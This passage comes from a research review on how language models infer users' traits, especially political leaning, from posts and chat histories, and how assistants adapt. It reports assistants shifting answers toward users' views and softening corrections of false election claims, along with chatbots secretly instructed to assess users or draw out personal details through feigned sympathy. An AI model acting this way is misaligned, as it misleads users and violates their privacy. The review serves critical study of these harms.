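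In the 2023 study, the human readers rated how hard each trait was to work out, from 1 to 5. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 85% at level 1 to 78% at level 3, then rose to 84% at level 4. Many level 4 cases depended on a fact that a human would have to look up, such as where people drink a certain local drink, and GPT-4 often knew it already. Party cues may work similarly, since a reader who has never heard of Rivian will learn nothing about the writer's party from a post about one.

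Staab and colleagues never released the Reddit profiles they used, for privacy reasons. Yukhymenko, Staab and colleagues (2024), in *A Synthetic Dataset for Personal Attribute Inference*, built a substitute called SynthPAI. They invented 300 people, had language models play them in simulated discussion threads, and collected 7,823 comments. Forty participants in a test could tell the invented comments from real ones only 51.9% of the time. GPT-4 was again the best of 18 models, inferring 76% of traits correctly.

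The people in SynthPAI are invented, so researchers know the true answers. But one language model may easily recognise another model's imitation of how a 50-year-old plumber writes. The researchers had also instructed the characters to let their backgrounds show strongly in their writing without stating them outright. SynthPAI covers the same eight traits as the earlier study, so it does not test political inference.

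### Newer models and other countries

Published tests have not kept up with new models. *GraphProfiler* (September 2026) tested its profiling method on GPT-4o, and its main test covered the eight traits in SynthPAI, none of which is political. *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (2025) used a team of AI agents to collect and analyse the activity of pseudonymous Reddit and Twitter users without human help. The agents found details such as occupations and health conditions.

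*Exploiting contextual information to improve stance detection in informal political discourse* (Sucu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether seven models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Grok-2, could tell if whoever wrote a post was on the left or the right. The posts came from politics.com, an old discussion forum whose users had described their own politics. Given a single post, the models were correct between 34% and 42.5% of the time.

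That is worse than tossing a coin, which should be right about half the time on a two-way question. The paper's user counts suggest an explanation. It reports 257 users with declared leanings, but only 184 of them were on the left (96) or the right (88). The other 73 were centrists, independents, libertarians and Greens. If those 73 stayed in the test, any answer of "left" or "right" would be wrong for them, and a coin toss would be right only about 36% of the time. Whatever the reason, the single-post scores are no evidence that the models did better than guessing.

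Sucu and colleagues then gave each model a summary of the author's other posts along with the post, and accuracy rose to between 53.5% and 74%. A language model wrote the summaries and included its own guess at the author's leaning, so the tested models may largely have been repeating that guess. The result still supports Lee and colleagues' main finding that a person's collected writing reveals much more than any one text. The choice of posts mattered more than the number, and ten to twenty posts with many political terms worked about as well as larger sets. Each score is based on only 200 posts, so the margin of error is six or seven points, and even the best model was wrong about a quarter of the time on a forum devoted to politics.

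Stronger models will probably do somewhat better. Staab and colleagues found that the smallest version of Llama 2 got 51% of traits right and the largest got 66%. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) also found that larger models generally did better within a family, such as Alibaba's Qwen3, but not reliably across families. For example, Google's Gemma model with 12 billion parameters beat a Qwen3 model with 14 billion. A short post about fishing may contain no clues for any model to find, so the gains are likely to be larger on long histories, where a stronger model has more clues to pick up.

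One recent experiment used questions closer to what people type to an assistant. In *Improving User Privacy in Personalized Generation* (2026), an OpenAI model tried to identify one trait of the person behind each of 200 questions by choosing from a set of plausible answers. It was right 55% of the time from the question alone. The six possible traits included political leaning, religion and occupation, and the paper reports only the combined accuracy for all six. The model may have been right more often about occupation than about political leaning.

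Evidence from outside the United States is limited. Lee and colleagues studied only Americans writing in English, and they warn that the cues may differ in other languages and political systems. *Open, Closed, or Small Language Models for Text Classification?* (2023) tested sorting Twitter users by party around Canada's 2021 election, with F1 scores of 0.95 to 0.98 for supporters of five parties. The score was about 0.67 for users with no party, but the test included only 28 of them. In India, Zaman and Garimella had a model predict how people voted in the 2024 parliamentary election, using records that included their Google searches.

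## How accurate inference is on real chat histories

On real chat histories, a language model can infer a person's country and gender fairly well, but the few results on politics are much weaker. The largest test, by Zaman and Garimella, had 1,057 participants living in India (456), Nigeria (206), Brazil (205) and Pakistan (190), who had signed up through Clickworker, a website that pays people for small online tasks. They donated their full ChatGPT histories up to February 2026 and gave their age, gender and country in a survey, so the researchers could check the model's guesses against their answers.

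The chat histories were long, with a median of 427 messages per user according to Zaman and Hoque (2026), who studied the same 1,057 people in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*.

### What people told ChatGPT outright

Zaman and Garimella used Llama 3.3 70B to search the donated messages for personal information and found some in 34.5% of them. Half the participants had disclosed personal information within the first 14% of their messages. About a quarter of the flagged messages concerned work or education, 18.7% concerned lifestyle and habits, and 11.6% concerned mood or personality.

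Only 1.5% of the flagged messages were about political views, or roughly one in every 190 messages overall. That share ranged from 1.0% in Brazil to 2.0% in India. The model could give each message only one label, so a teacher who complained about the government while asking for help with a job application would probably count under "job and education". The model was also instructed to assume that users were asking about themselves unless they clearly said otherwise, which probably raised the share of all messages flagged (34.5%). Even so, health seems to come up far more often than politics. Zaman and Hoque found personal health information in 21.3% of these users' conversations.

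### What the model inferred from the rest

The researchers tried to remove anything that would make inference trivial. Software had already replaced names, places and phone numbers with generic markers before the researchers received the histories. They then used Llama to flag messages in which users described themselves, for example as single mothers or as 22 years old, and left those messages out.

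The same model then read each user's remaining messages in chronological order, starting with the first 5% and adding 5% each time. At each step it predicted the user's country, gender and age bracket and gave two or three sentences of reasoning. The table compares its scores on the full histories with two baselines. The conventional classifier was trained on the vocabulary, writing style and topics in the participants' own data.

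| Trait | Always guessing the most common answer (weighted F1) | Conventional classifier (weighted F1) | Llama (weighted F1) | Llama's accuracy on the first 5% | Llama's accuracy on everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.86 | 59% | 81% |
| Gender | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 73% | 76% |
| Age (four brackets) | 0.23 | 0.48 | 0.51 | 43% | 52% |

Country was the easiest attribute to infer, partly because many Brazilians wrote in Portuguese. The accuracy of 81% is a better guide here than the F1 of 0.86. The F1 is higher because the model could name any country, but the score covers only four. When the model placed a Pakistani in the United States, the mistake lowered recall for Pakistan but not precision for any of the four.

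The model identified gender correctly for 76% of people, while always guessing "male" would have been right for 66%. For age, it barely beat the conventional classifier.

Zaman and Garimella also measured how much of a person's history the model needed before its guess became right and stayed right. The median was 5% for both country and gender, which was the smallest share they tested and about 20 messages in a typical history. For age it was 70%. They conclude that the first 5% already contains most of the signal for country and gender. That fits gender, where accuracy rose by only three points afterwards, but accuracy on country rose by 22 points, so later messages mattered for country. The measure is undefined for anyone the model never got right, so it describes the easier cases.

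More text sometimes made the model less accurate. It correctly placed 94% of Brazilians after reading a quarter of their messages, but only 81% after reading all of them, perhaps because some used more English later.

The researchers chose Llama 3.3 after it beat three smaller open models in a trial. Accuracy at inferring country rose steadily with model size, from 68% for a model with 8 billion parameters to 83% for Llama, which has 70 billion. Llama 3.3 came out in late 2024. As with forum posts, newer models would probably do better, unless they refused the task.

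### Four stereotypes

The researchers read 600 of the model's explanations, 200 for each trait, to find out how it reached its guesses. They found four recurring assumptions.

The model treated questions about programming, Linux, finance or security as signs that the user was a man. It labelled 165 of the 360 women as men, but only 56 of the 697 men as women. It treated advanced technical skill as a sign that someone lived in the West, and fluent English without local slang or prices as a sign that they were American. It got the right country for 95% of Indians but only 75% of Nigerians and 53% of Pakistanis. It associated modern software and informal language with youth, and put none of the 59 participants aged 45 or over in the right age bracket, some of whom had discussed 3D modelling software.

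Zaman and Garimella write that the model labelled roughly a quarter of Nigerians and half of Pakistanis as American or British. That would be about 140 people, but they also report that the model gave those labels to only 113 participants of any nationality. The precision they report for India implies that the model also labelled about 60 people from other countries as Indian, and many of them were probably Pakistani.

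The explanations are imperfect evidence because a model's stated reasons may differ from what produced its answer. But they are more convincing since the errors occur where the four assumptions predict.

A stereotype can raise a model's average score. Most of the people in this sample who asked about Linux were probably men, so guessing "male" would often be right, but it would be wrong for the women who asked. The same could happen with politics. The illustrator, a self-employed artist in Chicago, fits a common picture of a Democrat, so a model would probably get her party wrong if she votes Republican.

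### Why redaction fails

Removing names, places and self-descriptions from chat logs does not hide a user's country or gender. The remaining clues are spread over hundreds of messages, in the language people write in, the exams they prepare for and the things they buy. A filter that checks one message at a time can approve all of them, even though together they make the user's country clear.

The researchers used Llama both to filter the messages and to make the guesses. They argue that this gave the guesser no advantage over the filter, since the same model had already classified every remaining message as harmless. But the two tasks differ, because the filter worked on single messages and the guesser worked on the whole history.

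The filter probably also missed some explicit self-declarations, which may explain part of the model's success. The researchers write that they removed 100% of them, but the check they describe is one author reviewing a sample of 100 messages, which can't support a claim that strong.

Redaction could make some mislabelling worse. If a software engineer mentions that she is a mother and the filter deletes that message, the model can base its inference only on her questions about Linux. Instead of relying on filters, Zaman and Garimella recommend keeping shared logs in controlled systems, requiring recipients to agree not to profile anyone, and testing what a model can still infer from filtered data.

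### Voting preference in India

The politics test covered 212 of the Indian participants, who also donated their Google and YouTube histories and stated how they had voted in the 2024 general election. Llama guessed each person's vote separately from each kind of record, choosing between the ruling party, the main opposition and another party. The table gives the weighted F1 for each kind of record.

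| Trait | ChatGPT | Google searches | YouTube searches | YouTube videos watched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voting preference | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.29 |
| Monthly income | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| Age bracket | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.39 |
| Religion | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.72 |
| Education | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Gender | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

The best score for voting preference was lower than the best score for any of the other five traits. Religion, by comparison, was easy to infer from YouTube searches because people searched for prayers and rituals by name.

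A score of 0.52 is better than random guessing among three equally common options, which would score about 0.33. The more important comparison is with always guessing the most popular option. Zaman and Garimella give that baseline for their main tests but not for voting, and they don't report how many people chose each party. Always guessing the ruling party would score 0.33 if half the group voted for it, and 0.53, slightly better than the model, if two-thirds did.

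The F1 for gender on the same 212 people was 0.88, but always guessing "male" would score 0.74 because 174 of them were men. From the ChatGPT logs, the model correctly identified only 20 of the 38 women.

It is also unclear how much of the 0.52 comes from inference. The filter's instructions mention age, gender, family role, religion and background, but not politics. The researchers classed some of the flagged messages as political views, so the filter probably removed some political statements. But a user who wrote that they had voted for the ruling party would not have broken any of the filter's rules, and the model could have read the answer directly from the message.

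The question also had no suitable answer among its three options for people who didn't vote, and the youngest participants, who were 18 in February 2026, were too young to vote in 2024. The prompt included a sample answer that used an interest in the government's infrastructure projects as evidence of a vote for the ruling party. This may have encouraged the model to make the same inference about people who were only looking up a new road.

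The comparison between the four kinds of record is more reliable, because the people and the options were the same each time. Chat logs revealed more about voting than the videos people watched did. ChatGPT and Google searches differed by only six points, which could easily be chance with 212 people. At best, the test suggests that a full chat history gives a weak clue to someone's vote. It doesn't show that an observer with that history would do better than one who assumed everyone supports the most popular party.

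### American students rate the guesses

Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) also tested political inference in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*. They gave 38 American college students a chatbot running OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Mini and asked them to use it for two weeks in place of their usual assistant. The students sent an average of 90 messages each. Seventeen were liberal, 10 were moderate and 11 were conservative.

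The researchers then gave each student's conversations to two models, and each model wrote a short paragraph describing the student's political views. The students rated the description by GPT-4.1 Mini as at least somewhat accurate in 71% of cases, and the one by Claude Sonnet 4 in 45%.

These percentages aren't comparable with an F1 score for party labels. A paragraph saying that someone is pragmatic, cares about fairness and distrusts extremes would seem somewhat accurate to many people. Showing the students descriptions of other participants would have revealed how much of the 71% came from vague wording, but the researchers didn't do this. The conversations also still included any political opinions the students had stated.

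The models in the experiment could decline to guess, unlike Llama in the Indian test, and they declined far more often about politics than about personality. Jain and colleagues suggest that everyday questions reveal less about users' politics than about their personality, which fits with how rarely users state political views to assistants.

The two tests suggest that party is harder to infer from chats than from forum posts, where Lee and colleagues reached an F1 of about 0.80 per person. But the comparison is loose, because Lee and colleagues' test included only two parties and nobody has run the same test on both kinds of text.

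### How much one conversation can reveal

Inferring a trait doesn't always require a long chat history if a conversation is about that trait. In *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (October 2026), Wang, Keedy and colleagues tried to measure how much personal information a single conversation about mental health reveals. They used simulated users because collecting real conversations with detailed medical profiles would itself have been a privacy risk.

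The researchers took 240 profiles from an American national health survey and had Claude play each person, with instructions to treat personal details as private and deflect questions that felt too sensitive. GPT-5.4 played the chatbot, without seeing the profile. They then gave each conversation back to GPT-5.4 and asked it to infer 21 facts about the person, such as age, occupation and history of counselling.

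The model found evidence for about nine of the 21 facts per conversation. For those facts, its first guess was right 76.5% of the time, and one of its first three guesses was right 94.3% of the time. Overall, it recovered 33% of each profile counting only first guesses and 41% counting all three. The three-guess figures are too high for some facts. For example, the scale for psychological distress has only three levels, so three guesses always include the right one.

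Wang and colleagues compared the simulated conversations with transcripts of real counselling sessions. The model found evidence for about the same number of facts in both (9.0 and 9.1), but the facts were different. It could guess how depressed the person was in 86% of the simulated conversations but only 27% of the real ones. It could guess the person's sex in 25% of the simulated conversations and 86% of the real ones. Real people seem to mention ordinary biographical details in passing much more often than the simulated ones did.

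None of the 21 facts was political, so the study provides little direct evidence about inferring party or voting. It suggests that a conversation's subject matters more than its length, since longer conversations revealed only slightly more. Someone who spends ten minutes getting help with an angry letter about immigration has probably revealed more about their politics than someone who has asked about spreadsheets for a year.

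Smaller models seem to pick up much less from a conversation. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026) trained simple classifiers to predict users' demographic groups from the internal activations of two small models, Gemma and Llama, while the models processed a conversation. The macro F1 scores mostly stayed below 0.3, although Gemma beat the baselines for most traits.

### Personality

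Personality is a useful comparison for politics because both usually have to be inferred from many small signs. Researchers have tested personality inference on conversations more often than political inference, with mixed results.

In *Can LLMs Infer Conversational Agent Users' Personality Traits from Chat History?*, Cögendez, Zimmermann and Zufferey (2026) collected 62,090 ChatGPT conversations from 668 people, who also took a standard test of the "Big Five" personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and emotional stability. The researchers trained RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019 that classifies text, to sort users into three groups for each trait.

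The trained models beat random guessing in several cases, but not all. The clearest example was extraversion in conversations about relationships and personal reflection, where accuracy was 44% better than the baseline in relative terms. If the baseline were one in three, the model would have been right a little less than half the time.

Desmarais (2026), in *AI can predict your personality from chat history, study finds*, reports that the highest accuracy was 61%. She says the models did best on agreeableness and emotional stability, had trouble with conscientiousness, and improved when they had more conversations to analyse. The highest accuracy across many combinations of traits and topics will usually be better than the typical result, partly through luck.

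Off-the-shelf models have done worse. *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?* (Zhu, Jin and Coifman, 2025) tested three of them on transcripts of interviews in which American adults talked about recent emotional and social experiences. The highest correlation between a model's scores and people's own answers was 0.27, for a question about laziness. Agreement on categories was barely better than chance, and the models tended to rate people as more agreeable and conscientious than they rated themselves.

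The models were nevertheless very consistent, giving nearly the same scores when the researchers repeated the test. This only shows that a model makes the same mistakes each time, so asking it twice about someone's party would be a poor way to check its answer.

Cögendez and colleagues may have gotten stronger results because they had far more text per person, about 93 conversations on average, and trained on people whose personality scores they already knew. But more text didn't reliably help in the interview study, where correlations were highest when the model read about 1,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) and lower when it read the full transcript.

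The chatbot's behavior also makes a large difference to accuracy. In *Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions*, Peters, Cerf and Matz (2024) had 566 Americans each exchange 15 messages with a GPT-4 chatbot that had been given one of three instructions. GPT-4 then scored each user's personality from the transcript. The average correlation between these scores and the users' own test scores was 0.12 when the chatbot was told to act as a helpful assistant, 0.22 when it was told to get to know the user, and 0.44 when it was secretly told to assess the user's personality. Users found the secret assessment about as natural and pleasant as the conversation meant to get to know them, and they liked both more than the ordinary assistant.

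## What assistants infer during a conversation and how companies use it

An ordinary assistant adapts to its user even without secret instructions to assess them, because it generates each reply from the whole conversation so far. If the Chicago illustrator had asked all three of her questions in one chat, the model's answer about Taylor Swift would have depended partly on text that mentioned the illustrator's job and a march.

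### What carries over to the next conversation

A new chat normally starts without this information, but two features can carry it over. Custom instructions are text that the user writes once and the software adds to every conversation. Memory is a set of notes that the software keeps about the user. In ChatGPT it consists of saved memories, which are specific details, and chat history, which draws on earlier conversations more generally. In 2025 it emerged that ChatGPT also held a profile summary of its users. Users can choose a "Temporary Chat" to keep a conversation from using or updating memory.

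Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025), in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, found that OpenAI's help pages don't explain how ChatGPT selects or combines information from past chats. They tried to find out by planting political views in the memory of new accounts running GPT-4o. They chose four views common among Democratic voters on abortion, guns, vaccination, and diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programmes. They wanted one account to remember these views and another to remember the opposite views.

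ChatGPT saved nothing when the researchers only repeated the statements, up to ten times. For the Democratic account, it saved a view on abortion only after eight messages of discussion, but then saved support for DEI and gun control at the first mention. For the Republican account, it saved nothing at first after eleven messages in favour of gun rights, and it answered 20 messages against DEI and 10 about vaccine worries with counterarguments. It saved the views on DEI and vaccines only when the researchers explicitly told it to remember them.

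The researchers built up each account's memory only once, so the difference may be partly due to chance. It still suggests that ChatGPT's memory is a poor record of someone's politics, since it may omit a view the person has repeated many times. It could also store a guess as a fact. If ChatGPT noted that the illustrator "is organising a march" after her question about a permit, later conversations would build on that note, even if she had only been asking on a friend's behalf.

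A short profile of a user can affect an assistant's answers more than the conversations it came from. Jain and colleagues had a model condense two weeks of chats from each of their 38 students into a memory profile. They then asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts, adapted from Reddit posts whose authors other users had judged to be in the wrong. With no information about the student, Gemini 2.5 Pro found no fault with the person asking in 30% of its replies. That share rose by 12 percentage points when the researchers added the student's full chat history, and by 45 points when they added the memory profile instead. For Claude Sonnet 4, the increases were 2 and 33 points. GPT-5.1 showed no significant change with either.

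The profile came with an instruction to personalise the answer, and the researchers suspect this instruction mattered more than the facts about the student. Commercial memory features may work differently, and their makers disclose little about them.

### Placing users on a political scale

Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, tested whether assistants register a user's politics during a conversation. The experiment ran 7,500 scripted conversations with Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3, Google's Gemma 4, Mistral Small 3.2 and DeepSeek V4 Flash. In most of them, a scripted user greeted the system, gave opinions on a subject over several messages and thanked it. The user then asked a direct question, such as whether abortion should be legal, and pressed twice for a straight answer. If the subject was political, the user finally asked the system to place them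 on a scale from 0 (conservative) to 10 (liberal).

For abortion, Timoneda wrote five versions of the user, from strongly against to strongly in favour of legal abortion, and ran each version 50 times with each system. The table gives each version's average placement and the number of conversations, out of 250, in which the system gave a number.

| System | Gave a number | Strongly against | Moderately against | Undecided | Moderately in favour | Strongly in favour |
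|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 73 | 0.3 | 3.1 | 5.0 | 6.0 | 8.4 |
| Claude | 80 | 3.8 | 4.2 | 6.6 | 6.7 | 7.9 |
| Grok | 248 | 0.1 | 2.1 | 5.0 | 5.2 | 9.8 |
| DeepSeek | 167 | 0.1 | 3.2 | 5.0 | 5.1 | 9.9 |
| Mistral | 128 | 3.1 | 4.1 | 6.1 | 6.5 | 8.0 |
| Gemma | 124 | 0.0 | 1.8 | 5.0 | 5.1 | 10.0 |

All six systems put the five groups in the right order. They did nearly as well on Catalan independence (from unionist to pro-independence) and climate change, but Claude and Grok swapped some neighbouring groups. Claude, for example, placed strong climate sceptics slightly closer to the liberal end than moderate sceptics.

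The task was easy because the users had already voiced their opinions. The one most strongly against abortion called it murder and promised to vote only for candidates who would ban it. Such statements are much closer to disclosures than to the faint hints in a question about tax forms. Grok, DeepSeek and Gemma still had trouble telling milder opinions apart, giving almost the same score to an undecided user and one who wanted abortion to be legal with limits.

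Timoneda concludes that the systems correctly inferred the users' general ideology from their views on one issue, but the scripted users had no other views, and so no general ideology to infer. Gemma scored the user's general ideology as 0 whenever it placed the user most strongly against abortion. A real person with that view might also want higher taxes and stronger unions, which would make a score of 0 badly wrong.

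GPT may infer users' politics more often than its low count in the table suggests. It placed users politically in 207 of 250 conversations about Catalonia but in only 4 of 250 about climate change, so it may decline to share a guess on some subjects. If a user asks an assistant what it thinks their politics are and gets no answer, they have learned little about whether their politics will affect its other replies.

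### How answers change with the user

Timoneda had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 score the systems' answers on abortion from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases). An answer that set out both sides without choosing one counted as a refusal. Both models were also among the systems tested, but the main results held when Timoneda used either model's scores alone.

GPT took a position in 93% of its answers and moved toward the user, averaging 8.4 for the strongest supporters of legal abortion, 6.8 for users who had revealed nothing about themselves, and 4.8 for the strongest opponents. Gemma refused to take a position in all 900 of its answers. Claude refused almost everyone, but took a position in 35% of its answers to the strongest opponents. Grok, DeepSeek and Mistral also refused most of the time. When Grok did answer, its averages ranged from almost 0 for the strongest opponents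 to only about 4 for the strongest supporters.

A refusal did not always mean the system had been neutral. DeepSeek declined about three-quarters of the direct questions on abortion, but its earlier replies, given while users were still describing their views, had leaned toward those views. Its replies to the last of those messages averaged 2.9 for the strongest opponents and 6.9 for the strongest supporters.

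Researchers call this kind of agreement sycophancy and usually attribute it to training. Developers train models partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to prefer answers that agree with them. Timoneda's test with a harmless subject fits this explanation. When users gave their opinion on pineapple as a pizza topping, every system shifted toward it. The developers seem to have restrained the same tendency on politics to different degrees.

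On questions with settled answers, the assistants mostly did not adapt their answers to the user's views. All six systems condemned Nazism even to a user who sympathised with it. On climate change, GPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Mistral gave sceptics practically the same answer as everyone else. Gemma took no position in nearly half of its answers to sceptics. Grok's answers scored 9.6 out of 10 for agreement with the scientific consensus when it had no information about the user, but 6.8 with the strongest sceptics.

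A new version of an assistant can respond differently to the same person. Timoneda ran the same abortion script on Grok 3 in February 2026 and on Grok 4.3 in July. Grok 3 moved toward users on both sides, while Grok 4.3 moved toward opponents of abortion but no longer toward its supporters. With refusals counted as a neutral 5, the two versions averaged 5.1 and 4.7, so comparing only the averages would have missed most of the change. The paper's results can't establish whether Grok's developer, xAI, intended the change.

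Users cannot easily notice any of this because each sees only their own conversation. Timoneda also found that neither OpenAI's published rules for its models nor Anthropic's statement on political even-handedness explains how a system should treat someone whose politics it has inferred.

Timoneda reached the GPT, Claude and Grok models through the companies' developer interfaces and ran the other three on local machines. These setups differ somewhat from the consumer apps that people use, which may add their own instructions, filters and memory.

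#### Elections, vaccines and news sources

In *AI Pandering*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2026) found similar shifts in ChatGPT and Grok. They had a DeepSeek model play five characters, from an extreme conservative to an extreme liberal, and discuss immigration, elections and vaccines with each chatbot. The characters never stated their ideology, but they argued for their views at length. Given only a character's opening message, GPT-4o often confused the two conservative characters with each other, but was much better at sorting messages into liberal, centrist and conservative.

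The chatbots recommended different news sources to different characters. Grok suggested conservative outlets, particularly Fox News, to a wider range of characters than ChatGPT did. The researchers also asked the chatbots whether many illegal immigrants had voted in the 2020 presidential election. ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, gave a flat "no" more than 85% of the time to centrists and liberals, but only 60–70% of the time to extreme conservatives. Its other answers to extreme conservatives usually mentioned "concerns" or "allegations" before explaining that investigators had found no evidence.

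ChatGPT's answers didn't vary in this way when the researchers asked whether vaccines do more harm than good or what mainly causes global warming, and Grok's varied only slightly. Bisbee and colleagues suggest that the chatbots adapt where they can soften an answer without making it false. They can do that with the election question, but hedging on vaccines could be medical misinformation.

*AI Pandering* mainly reports that the chatbots converged on the user's initial view in 60–90% of conversations. That figure is less informative than it looks because the simulated users were told to win the chatbot over and also decided when they had succeeded. A model playing the user would report success too often if it mistook politeness for agreement. ChatGPT may also have been giving way to a persistent debater, which does not require inferring anything about the debater's politics.

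#### Subjects the user never mentioned

If a user says that abortion is murder and the assistant then softens its answer on abortion, it is responding to a view the user stated. If it had inferred the user's broader politics, its answers on other subjects would change too. Timoneda tested for this by ending each abortion conversation with a question about gun control. Only Grok's answers on guns moved toward the user's side, and that shift was not statistically significant when Claude alone scored the answers. The two judges also agreed much less about answers on guns than about answers on abortion.

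Karadal and Keküllüoğlu found some signs that ChatGPT makes this inference. They entered the four Republican views as custom instructions and asked for three ways to improve America. The answer included finishing the border barriers and favouring immigrants who would benefit American workers, although none of the four views concerned immigration. With the Democratic views, ChatGPT suggested automatic voter registration and clean energy. When asked for the world's three biggest problems, it listed climate change first for the Democratic account with memory and war first for the Republican one.

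Other answers barely differed. The news stories and scientific developments that ChatGPT chose had no clear connection to the stored views, and its explanations of climate change were similar for everyone. The researchers asked only eight questions, mostly once for each set of stored views, and ChatGPT's answers vary from one attempt to the next. Measured by the share of words in common, answers from the two Republican versions (memory and custom instructions) were no more alike than answers from the Republican and Democratic memory versions. The border barriers are striking, but researchers would need to repeat the question many times to learn how often they come up.

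The only evidence here from real conversations comes from the students in Jain and colleagues' study. For each of ten subjects, such as taxes or immigration, a model described one policy the government could adopt, once with access to the student's chat history and once without. The students then rated, on a four-point scale, how closely each description matched their views.

Adding the history made no significant difference on average, but it did when the model had inferred the student's politics correctly. Students who rated the model's summary of their politics "very accurate" also rated its policy descriptions a quarter to half a point closer to their views, compared with cases where it had declined to guess. The same students rated both the summaries and the descriptions, so generous raters may account for part of the link. Political inference seems to affect ordinary answers, but the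 effect in this study was modest.

### Chatbots built to collect personal details

So far the assistants were only trying to be helpful. Staab and colleagues' chatbot, with its hidden instruction to draw out personal details, had only simulated users. Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025), in *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, tried the idea on 502 real people, whom they assigned at random to one of 12 chatbots. The chatbots combined three open models with four styles of conversation:

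- An ordinary chatbot had no instruction to collect anything.
- A direct chatbot asked openly for personal details at every turn.
- A useful chatbot answered the user's request before asking for details.
- A sympathetic chatbot also offered emotional support, told short stories about other people's experiences and promised confidentiality.

All three data-collecting chatbots obtained significantly more personal information than the ordinary one. The direct and useful chatbots obtained similar amounts, and the sympathetic one obtained less. But users thought the sympathetic chatbot posed less of a privacy risk than the other two, and they trusted it about as much as the ordinary one. Zhan and colleagues call the sympathetic approach the most effective, which is reasonable only if being effective means avoiding suspicion as well as collecting information.

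Suspicion affected the quality of the information. The researchers checked some participants' statements against the details those participants had given Prolific, the recruitment website, and found that 40 people had made false statements. Of these, 33 had talked to the direct or the useful chatbot and only 4 to the sympathetic one. An observer who wants accurate information may therefore do better with a chatbot that collects less information.

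Conversation also got far more people to disclose personal details than a form did. In a separate comparison, the researchers invited people to fill in their details before chatting, in return for a more personalised experience. Only 24% gave any, compared with more than 90% of those who talked to the collecting chatbots. People may have been unusually willing to talk because they were in a paid study. But many lied to the chatbot about facts they had already given to Prolific, which suggests they were wary of it.

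The trial measured what people revealed but did not test whether the chatbots could infer their politics. The most common disclosures were age, hobbies and country, followed by gender, nationality and job title. A model could use such details to guess which party someone supports, and the person might never realise they had revealed anything about their politics.

Building such a chatbot takes little money or skill. Zhan and colleagues used models that anyone can download, and the smaller two can run without a server. They also note that OpenAI's store alone has more than three million customised chatbots, which outsiders can create by writing instructions. The illustrator might come across one that offers free advice to people planning their first protest. If it kindly asked what the march was about and who else was coming, the questions would seem natural.

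### Advertising

Choosing adverts gives the companies that run the large assistants a more ordinary reason to learn about their users. According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT*, the adverts a person sees depend on the subject of the conversation, past chats and memories, and which adverts the person has hidden or clicked on. Advertisers receive only total views and clicks, not the conversations.

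Advertisers on ChatGPT describe the kinds of conversation in which their product might be relevant, rather than choosing individual people. OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* calls these descriptions "context hints". OpenAI's system combines them with the content of the advert, the conversation and, if the user allows personalisation, information from the user's wider activity in ChatGPT. According to Help Net Security's *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about*, people who decline personalisation still get adverts based on the current subject and limited information such as their general location and type of device.

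Two of OpenAI's advertising rules deal with politics. Its help page for users rules out adverts near conversations about politics, personal health or mental health. Its *Ad policies*, in a copy from June 2026, lists political content among the categories of advert that OpenAI restricts or doesn't accept, and notes that the list may change. Under these rules, a user who asks whom to vote for should see no advert beside the answer, and a campaign can't freely buy space in ChatGPT.

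The rules depend on OpenAI recognising a political conversation. That is easy when someone asks about a candidate, but harder when the illustrator asks about a permit for a march. The obvious method, a fixed list of political words, did badly in Zu's searches.

A ban on political adverts also does not forbid learning about people's politics. Interest in some non-political products is probably a clue to a person's party, as Facebook Likes were for Kosinski and colleagues. A maker of hunting gear could legitimately describe the conversations that suit its adverts. OpenAI would not tell the company who had seen an advert, but anyone who clicked would arrive at the company's website. If each advert led to a separate page, the company would know roughly what sort of conversation each visitor had been having. That is a weak clue to someone's party, but the company could combine it with whatever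 else it knows about the visitor.

OpenAI also says that clicking on or hiding an advert adds nothing to ChatGPT's memory. But if a user asks about an advert, ChatGPT can use that conversation in later chats, provided the user has left the chat history setting on.

Meta uses people's conversations with its AI assistant to choose the adverts they see on its other services. Jain and colleagues note that the Meta AI app also uses people's activity on Facebook and Instagram to tailor its answers. A company that owns both a social network and an assistant can therefore combine people's private questions with the pages they follow and the friends they have. This gives it far more material for guessing someone's politics than a chat history alone, although European law limits what it may do with such guesses.

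### Does knowing someone's politics make persuasion easier?

A common worry about political inference is that someone will use it to change votes. Conversations with AI can change opinions. Timoneda cites experiments in which these conversations reduced belief in conspiracy theories by about 20% and shifted people's candidate preferences and policy views.

A chatbot may be able to change someone's mind without knowing their politics. Someone who disagrees with it about immigration will usually explain why, and the chatbot can answer that objection directly. A party label inferred from earlier chats about fishing adds little, and it may be wrong. Inferring someone's politics should be more useful for choosing a message before the person has said anything, as a campaign does when it sends out leaflets, or for deciding whom to approach at all.

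The assistants in the experiments above also mostly adapted to users' views instead of trying to change them. GPT moved toward its users' views on abortion, and ChatGPT softened its correction about illegal voting for people likely to believe the claim. An assistant that does this doesn't change how people vote. The more likely harm is that they become more certain of what they already think, or keep a false belief that a plain answer would have corrected. The simulated users in these experiments had no real opinions to change, and Jain and colleagues did not measure whether their students' opinions shifted, so none of the studies shows how large that harm is.

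Someone who wanted to sway voters would have to instruct a chatbot to argue against the user's views, or to present a candidate in the terms most likely to appeal to that user. Zhan and colleagues' results suggest that how a chatbot talks to users may matter as much as what information it has about them. Their sympathetic chatbot started with no information about its users, yet they trusted it as much as one with no hidden purpose.

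## Why intentions and dissent are harder to infer than party leaning

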